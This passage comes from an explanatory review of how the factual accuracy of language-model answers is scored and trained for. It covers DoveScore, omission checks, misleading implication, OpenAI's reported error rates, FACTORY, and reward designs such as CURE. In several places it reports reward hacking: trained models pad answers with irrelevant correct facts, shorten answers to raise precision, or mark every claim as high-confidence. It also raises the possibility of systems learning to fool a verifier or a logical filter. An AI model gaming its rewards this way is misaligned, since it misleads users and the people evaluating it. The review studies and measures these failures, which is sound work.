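FActScore did no better than guessing, and a stronger verifier wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would accept every event in both versions. Judging the whole text worked better, but still not well. The models with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored about 0.50, while most of the larger ones did clearly better. Much stronger models have appeared since this test and would probably do better as whole-text judges.

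*DoveScore* adds a check on the order of events. A language model first separates claims about events ("Lindqvist joined the committee") from descriptions that don't depend on time ("cod are fish"), and checks both against the source. It then lists the supported events twice, first in the order given by the source and then in the order implied by the text. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs whose order differs between the two lists.

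DoveScore = *E* × event precision × order score + (1 − *E*) × description precision

Here *E* is the share of claims about events. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported, but reverses the order of a quarter of the event pairs. Its factual precision is 100%, and its DoveScore is 0.8 × 1 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.80.

DoveScore's average is only 0.01 higher than that of the same model judging the whole text, and on the hardest summaries it did slightly worse. One reason may be that DoveScore counts all pairs of events equally. If a text swaps two neighbouring events out of ten, only one of the 45 pairs changes, so the order score is still 0.98. Yet that swap might reverse who started a fight, while swapping the arrival of two unrelated letters may not matter.

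### Missing caveats

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that a summary can be fully supported by its source but leave out a condition or qualification that the source's meaning depends on. A check for omissions therefore has to start from the source.

Their method replaces a claim in the source with alternatives of the same type, such as changing "for adults only" to "for children only". A language model then calculates how probable the summary is given each version of the source. If the probability barely changes, the summary probably doesn't reflect that claim. But the result also depends on how the summary is worded, so it doesn't directly measure whether the summary covers the claim. Someone must also choose which claims to test.

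*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trains a program on hospital records to learn which sentences clinicians included in summaries they wrote before language models were in wide use. When the program checks an AI-written summary, it lists the sentences that a clinician would probably have included but the summary does not cover. Checking a summary takes less than 20 seconds and costs $0.03 to $0.13. The program predicted what clinicians include better than a language model asked to judge each sentence. However, clinicians also leave out things that matter, and the program may repeat their omissions.

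Language models can miss important omissions even when assessing a summary. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on court work, describes a case in which South Korea's Supreme Court declared a mortgage contract void and rejected the lower court's reasoning. One summary gave the correct outcome but left out the rebuttal, and the model Qwen3.5-9B accepted the summary. A lawyer who relied on it would know the outcome but could misunderstand the Supreme Court's reasoning.

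Each rewrite can remove more of these details. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of language models claims about disputed moral and political questions and had them discuss each question for three rounds. They classed a claim as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interpreted or judged the issue. By the end, between a fifth and almost three quarters of the critical claims had disappeared from the models' answers, depending on the model, the subject and who could read whose messages.

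Omitting a critical claim doesn't always make an answer misleading, and every short answer has to leave things out. People also disagree about what is critical. The annotators' agreement on this was 0.54, compared with 0.95 on whether an answer took its assigned side. Weighted recall can penalize missing caveats only if someone has listed them and given them enough weight.

### Links that nobody stated

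A text can also lead readers to an unsupported conclusion by placing true statements side by side. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using posts about the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. Some posts place a police officer at the scene when the attack began, and later ones report that the officer had died. A language model concluded that the officer was the first victim, though the posts did not establish the order of the deaths.

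The researchers tested fourteen models with 1,090 rumours about six news events. The models read truthful posts that suggested the rumours without stating them, and twelve of the models accepted more than 65% of the rumours. Acceptance stayed above 50% when the researchers took a vote across five runs of a model or had another model review the conclusions.

These rates apply to posts chosen to suggest a rumour, so they would probably be lower for ordinary news. They also measure how often the models accepted something the posts had not established, which could still be true. The experiment tested models, so it doesn't show how many people would draw the same conclusions.

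Unsupported conclusions are also common in public debate. In *RCMN*, Yi (2026) studied 2,216 public messages that fact-checkers had investigated. Annotators identified a way of misleading in 2,052 of them. The most common was encouraging a conclusion that the evidence didn't support (24.8% of the 2,052). Exaggeration came next (22.8%), then omission (17.6%), which was slightly more common than fabrication or alteration (16.1%). Fact-checkers choose what to investigate, so these shares may not hold for public messages in general.

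One post in the collection gives accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies. It implies that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it, but doesn't mention the pandemic or the temporary relief payments. A checker that looks only at the numbers would find nothing wrong.

### Why logic can't settle the question

Some fact-checking systems translate statements into formal logic and accept a claim if it follows from verified premises. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that this can't show whether a statement misleads, because people draw conclusions that formal logic does not. Suppose that a system has verified one premise, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It could then accept each of these statements:

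| Statement that follows from the premise | What readers may infer |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France or some other European countries will go up 10%. | Tariffs for other countries might go up |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | They might not go up |
| If interest rates do not fall, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates fall, tariffs will not go up |

The first statement follows because "A or B" is true whenever A is. The third follows because standard logic treats "if B, then A" as true whenever A is true, even if B has nothing to do with A. The premise supports none of the inferences in the right-hand column, and it rules out the second.

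The argument also applies to claim-by-claim systems that test for entailment, since a statement that follows from true evidence can still mislead. The verifiers in these systems are usually language models, which may interpret "or" and "if" more the way people do and so reject some of these statements. Chan and colleagues rely on earlier research about how people reason and did not test how often real systems accept misleading statements.

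They respond to several objections. One is that few people who want to mislead would bother with statements like these, since a simple assertion is more persuasive. They reply that an AI system trained to get past a logical filter could learn to write them. Another objection is that a system could show its reasoning and let users decide. They answer that many users won't read the reasoning or won't notice what is misleading about it, and that users who ask a language model to read it for them are again relying on a model's judgement.

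Logic is still useful for fact-checking. In *SoK*, a review of 121 works, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) argue that most automated checkers give a verdict without a record that others could check. Formal methods can provide that record, for example by showing which premises a conclusion depends on. A logical proof can settle whether a claim follows from the evidence, but determining how readers will interpret the claim requires a different method.

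### Four ways to look for misleading texts

#### Add the implied claims to the list

Chan and colleagues suggest having a language model list what readers would probably infer from a statement. The system would check these implied claims too and lower the score for each one it could not verify. For the fishing company example, the list might include "The company influenced Lindqvist's conclusion", which a verifier would mark as unsupported.

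Yi's results give some reason to think that models can do the first part. Five models read public messages with some context and said what a reader would probably take from each one. Their answers fully matched the reference interpretation in 84% to 97% of cases. But the reference interpretations came from an AI-assisted process with human review, not from surveys of readers, and one of the tested models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had prepared the evidence for them.

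The models were much worse at identifying how a message misled, with a best macro-F1 of 0.52. They also had trouble recognizing messages that did not mislead. The best F1 for this category was 0.39, and the other four models scored below 0.2. The collection has only 63 such messages and the models weren't given the full evidence, but the result suggests automatic lists of implied claims could raise many false alarms.

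The proposal also has a problem that its authors raise against a different idea. People reasonably take "it is possible that the Fed will raise interest rates" to mean that it might not, although this doesn't follow in formal logic. Checking the implied claims with formal logic, as the authors propose, would therefore lower the score of a good statement. A verifier that interprets statements as people do could avoid this, but it would not provide the certainty of a proof.

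#### Check how the claims are related

D-FActScore checks whether claims are about the same person, and DoveScore checks whether events are in the right order. Each can identify a particular error, which makes the error easier to correct. But designers have to choose in advance which relationships to check. Neither would detect the missing result of the investigation or the suggestion about the fishing company. Chiang and Lee also acknowledge that D-FActScore would miss a false cause, as in a sentence that attributes Tokyo's population of 14 million to the height of Mount Fuji.

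A more general check tests whether the evidence directly supports the conclusion. Hu and colleagues built a program that looks for direct support for a rumour in each post and warns the model if it finds none. The warnings raised the accuracy of four models' decisions by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. However, such a check might reject a justified conclusion that no single source states, such as George Harrison's age when his first solo album came out.

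#### Judge the whole text as well

A judge that reads the whole text alongside its sources could in principle detect any of these problems, including ones nobody thought to list. In the MontageLie tests, such judges used no special method but did much better than FActScore and almost as well as DoveScore.

A language model acting as a judge may be misled by the same things as a reader. The models that accepted rumours had been given all the posts, and having another model review their conclusions did not solve the problem. It may help to ask the judge what the sources leave unresolved before it sees the text, but this would need testing. A single score for the whole text doesn't show an editor what to change, so the judge should name the false impression and the passages that create it.

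#### Test what readers come to believe

The most direct way to test whether a text misleads is to ask people questions after they read it. One group could read the text and another the full source, and both could then answer the same questions. Suppose 60% of those who read the text about Lindqvist think the committee rewarded one of its own members, compared with 5% of those who read the source. The text is then clearly misleading on this point, whatever its factual precision. The second group is necessary because some people may have already held the false belief or may misread even a clear account.

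This is too slow and expensive for routine use, and it only detects false beliefs that the questions ask about. But it could be used on a sample of texts to check whether the cheaper methods work. For example, a developer might compare the implied claims that a model lists with the conclusions that readers draw.

Readers won't always agree on what a text implies, and it may be that none of them is mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who says "I ate some of the cookies" could mean that they didn't eat them all, that they don't know whether they did, or, as an understatement, that they ate every one. Context often shows which meaning is intended, but a text's readers may know different things and read it for different reasons.

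Reporting how many readers drew a false conclusion would therefore be more informative than labeling a text "misleading" or "not misleading". The acceptable number depends on the consequences. An editor may decide to leave a text alone if one reader in twenty wrongly thinks that Lindqvist played the cello, but a text needs rewriting if the same share misunderstands who can safely take a drug.

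## How do current models score, and what happens when they are trained on the score?

OpenAI regularly publishes claim-level results for its models' long answers. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), models with web search answered questions typical of ChatGPT conversations, and a language model that could also search the web checked their answers for errors. By this measure, 4.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, compared with 12.7% for the older model o3.

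People who checked the same claims agreed with the grader on 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people. But disagreement on a quarter of the claims is large next to an error rate of 4.5%, so the exact rate is uncertain. The gap between the two models is wide enough that it is probably real.

A second test used the questions from LongFact and FActScore, this time with o3 as the grader. It listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the question, then searched the web and marked each one true, false or unsure. GPT-5 Thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, whether or not the models could search while answering.

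In 2026 OpenAI has mostly reported how much a new model improves on an older one. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) adds difficult questions about medicine, law and finance, again with a grader that can search the web. The Verge (2026) gives the main figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) introduces the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, and DataNorth's *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* reports their results.

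| New model | Older model | Questions | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Flagged conversations | Claims 23% more likely to be correct, 3% fewer answers with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Flagged conversations | 37.3% fewer wrong claims |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer wrong claims |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | 62% fewer answers with an error |
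| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | 68% fewer answers with an error |

The rows count different things, so a larger percentage doesn't mean a larger improvement. The flagged conversations may also favor new models, because OpenAI chose them for mistakes that its older models had made.

OpenAI again used flagged conversations to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, but both measures apply to the whole answer. One is whether the answer contains any error, and the other is whether it repeats the error the user flagged. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both, especially at settings that allow little reasoning.

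### Few wrong claims, many flawed answers

The accuracy of GPT-5.5's individual claims improved much more than the accuracy of its whole answers. OpenAI explains that the model makes more claims per answer than GPT-5.4, which gives it more chances to be wrong. The 23% probably means the share of wrong claims fell by 23%. For example, if an old model makes 10 claims per answer, gets 5% of its claims wrong, and its errors are independent, about 40% of its answers contain at least one error. A new model with a 23% lower error rate (3.85%) but 13 claims per answer would also have an error in about 40% of its answers.

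The results for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which came with OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), show a similar gap. According to the news site Aigazine, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong, but 5.8% of its answers had at least one major error.

In the same test, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong and 7.3% of its answers had a major error. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8% for the same model. The rate of wrong claims fell by three quarters while the rate of answers with a major error rose by half, so OpenAI had probably changed the questions, the grading or the version of the model. It is therefore safest to compare OpenAI's figures only within a single system card.

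An answer-level error rate also depends on whether it counts minor errors. In the earlier test, GPT-5 Thinking made about 7.5 claims per answer. If its errors were independent, about 29% of its answers would have contained at least one error, but only 4.8% contained a major one. The gap may exist because most errors were minor or because several occurred in the same answers.

### Short-answer tests

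Many published "hallucination rates" come from short factual questions and can't be compared with the rates above. On one such test, SimpleQA, GPT-5 Thinking without web search answered 55% of questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and declined the rest. A short question can ask for a single obscure fact, whereas a model writing a long answer has some choice about which facts to include.

Short-answer tests also define the rate differently. SimpleQA's 40% is a share of all questions. AA-Omniscience's rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The Decoder reports a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which had the highest accuracy at 57%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got 57 right and gave wrong answers to about 37 of the other 43. The rate was 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and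 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports results on both kinds of short question. According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a Google version of SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. These results give some indication of what the model knows, but they don't predict how many claims would be wrong in a biography it writes.

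### FACTORY: questions chosen because models fail them

In *FACTORY*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) set out to make a harder test for long answers. Language models wrote questions about subjects from Wikipedia and answered them, and the researchers kept the questions whose answers scored below 60% precision on VeriScore. People then edited or rejected questions that were subjective, ambiguous, unanswerable or likely to have a different answer next year. This left 10,156 questions, including a "hard" set of 421 on which some Claude and GPT models scored around 50%.

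The questions ask for specific details, such as what challenges Benni McCarthy faced in his first seasons as head coach of Cape Town City FC and how the team did in league and cup competitions. Older tests contain easier questions and some faulty ones. One question in LongFact asks about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494, before the United States existed.

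The researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 relevant passages for each question. People then searched online for support for the claims in 100 sentences per model on each test. They found support for over 90% of most models' claims on LongFact, about 85% on the hard part of FactBench, 75% on FACTORY and 60% on FACTORY's hard set.

The 40% of claims without support are not all false, since annotators could also mark a claim "inconclusive". The instructions were to include as many names, numbers and dates as possible, which makes mistakes more likely. The researchers also chose the hard questions because some of these same models had scored low on them, so the low result is partly due to that selection. The result shows that high scores on LongFact don't carry over to obscure subjects, but it is a poor estimate of how often models make mistakes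 in ordinary use.

Missing knowledge explains some of the failures. When the researchers replaced each hard question with simpler ones about the people and things it named, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better, but their scores were still low compared with those on other tests.

These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones probably do better. Training can also help small models. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, using rewards for factual answers. With no passages to consult, its precision on the hard set, as measured by VeriScore, rose from 22.2% to 54.8%.

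### Turning the score into a reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each one a reward. Training then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. A factuality score can serve as the reward if it is fast enough. VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel on 32 graphics processors, which cut the time to under five seconds.

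Precision is a risky reward because the easiest way to raise it is to write less. In one experiment, Llama wrote ten answers to each question and was trained to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

When training also rewards the number of correct claims, a model can raise its score by adding correct facts that don't answer the question. In early experiments, one model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Amatya and colleagues' garden-design answer included the same kind of padding.

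Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore combine three rewards:

Reward = *S* ÷ (*N* + 1) + λ × log(1 + *S*) + μ × *W*

*S* is the number of supported claims and *N* the total number of claims, so the first part is close to precision. The second part rewards detail, but each additional claim adds less than the last. *W* is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights of detail and overall quality.

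They trained Llama with several versions of this reward. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| What the reward includes | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reward | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
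| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

By claim scores alone, the model trained on the second reward does best, with the highest precision and many more supported claims than the original model. But GPT-4o judged its answers the worst, and the researchers found that they contained general statements barely relevant to the question. Adding the quality check lowers precision by a few points but removes most of this padding, which returns if the reward puts too much weight on detail.

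The precision reward did not reduce the number of supported claims here, possibly because the "+ 1" in the formula keeps very short answers from getting full marks. One correct claim earns a reward of 0.50, and ten correct claims earn 0.91.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries a different remedy. It gives a reward of 1 only if reference material supports every claim, and subtracts penalties for bad formatting and for problems with information density. An all-or-nothing rule favors short answers, so the method relies heavily on the density penalty to offset this. *Only Say What You Know* compares its own method with a VeriScore reward that includes detail and relevance, and with a yes-or-no reward based on a check against retrieved evidence.

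*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer for covering a checklist of relevant facts and for how truthful a separate model judges its claims to be. If the checklist were about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, facts about immigration law would earn nothing for coverage. The researchers prepare the checklist in advance from what the original model knows, which avoids web searches during training. The method should teach the model to use its knowledge better, but it can't reward correct information that the checklist lacks.

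### CURE: deciding which claims to make

A model trained only on correctness gives readers no way to tell which of its claims are uncertain. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) addresses this with a method called CURE. The model first reasons about the question, then lists the claims it might make, each with a confidence from 0 to 1. A program drops claims whose confidence is below a threshold (0.8 in the main tests), and the model writes its answer from the rest. LoVeC instead attaches confidence scores to whole sentences after the model writes them.

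One example Liu and Wang used to create training data concerns the Haymarket riot of 1886 in Chicago. The claim that police killed *two* demonstrators the day before has a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed *several* has 0.95. The reader would see only the second claim. This is a sensible way to handle conflicting sources, but it shows how training for accuracy can make answers vaguer. Factual precision counts both claims equally if they are supported.

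The training has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples in which another model has corrected the confidence scores to match VeriScore's verdicts. It then gets rewards for claims that are relevant, checkable and consistent with its reasoning.
2. The model learns to prefer a list with corrected confidence scores over an otherwise similar list with the original ones. The claims stay the same, so it learns about confidence and not about content.
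3. The model gets a reward for correct claims. The reward affects only the words of the claims, which protects the confidence scores from the second stage.

The reward in the third stage is:

Reward = number of correct claims − ε × total number of claims

With ε at 0.6, a correct claim adds 0.4 and a wrong one subtracts 0.6, so a claim raises the expected score only if it has more than a 60% chance of being correct. If ε were 0, wrong claims would not lower the score, and if it were 1, correct claims would not raise it and the model could do no better than stay silent. Liu and Wang found that setting ε to 1 made the model too cautious and reduced recall.

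They also tried training accuracy and confidence together with a single reward. The model became more accurate, but it gave about 95% of its claims a confidence above 0.9. As more of its claims became correct, it could earn a high reward by giving every claim high confidence.

The next table compares CURE with Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' model. Both started from the same small Llama model. AUROC measures how well the confidence scores separate correct claims from incorrect ones.

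| Questions | Precision, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Precision, CURE | AUROC, original Llama | AUROC, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactBench | 77.1% | 84.4% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| LongFact | 79.4% | 90.2% | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Biographies | 47.1% | 65.9% | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The second stage raised precision on biographies from 49.2% to 64.7%, which was most of the total gain. The reward for correct claims added only 1.2 points. Since the second stage teaches confidence, much of the improvement probably comes from leaving out doubtful claims.

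Liu and Wang measured recall against VeriFact's reference lists and report that it stayed close to the original model's. Users can raise the threshold to get a more accurate but less complete answer without retraining the model.

The confidence scores are still weak, with AUROCs of about 0.67. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on biographies grew from 12 to 19 percentage points. CURE also raised the precision of another small model, Qwen3-4B, from 53.2% to 80.4% on FactBench, but three quarters of that model's claims in biographies still lacked support.

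### Would a different evaluator find the same gains?

A model trained on a verifier's verdicts may learn to make claims that the verifier accepts, whether or not they are true. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tried to rule this out by using different models for training and final testing. Llama 3.3 70B extracted and checked claims during training, while the two small models that Song and colleagues had trained for VeriScore did so in the final tests. GPT-4o also replaced a small Llama model as the judge of quality. The gains remained, so the trained model had not just adapted to one verifier.

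But both versions of VeriScore extract the same kind of claim and look for support in Google's search results. A model could score higher on both by choosing claims that search results often confirm.

How much this could matter depends on the verifier's error rates. Suppose it accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The rise in measured precision from 45.0% to 68.1% would then correspond to a rise in true precision from 23% to 59%. If training made false claims more convincing, so that the verifier accepted 40% of them, true precision would have risen only to 51%. For true precision not to have risen at all, the verifier would have to accept 60% of false claims after training, which seems unlikely.

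The evidence that quality improved is weaker. GPT-4o picked the trained model's answers in 65.2% of comparisons on LongFact but only 47.1% on FACTORY's hard questions, where precision had improved most.

CURE's results depend more heavily on VeriScore, which both labelled the claims for training and scored the final tests. The comparison is also uneven, because CURE's list of claims went straight to the verifier, while VeriScore extracted the other models' claims from their text. Some of CURE's lead may therefore come from how it words and divides its claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* separates training from testing more clearly, because its rewards use no web search but its final test does.

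Checking against a different evidence source would be a harder test. When Amatya and colleagues switched from web results to Wikipedia, the ranking of differently trained models changed. People could also check a sample of answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues decided against this because they estimated it would cost $4 per answer. At that price, checking 100 answers each from the original and trained models would cost $800, and a 23-point gain in precision is large enough to detect in a sample of that size.
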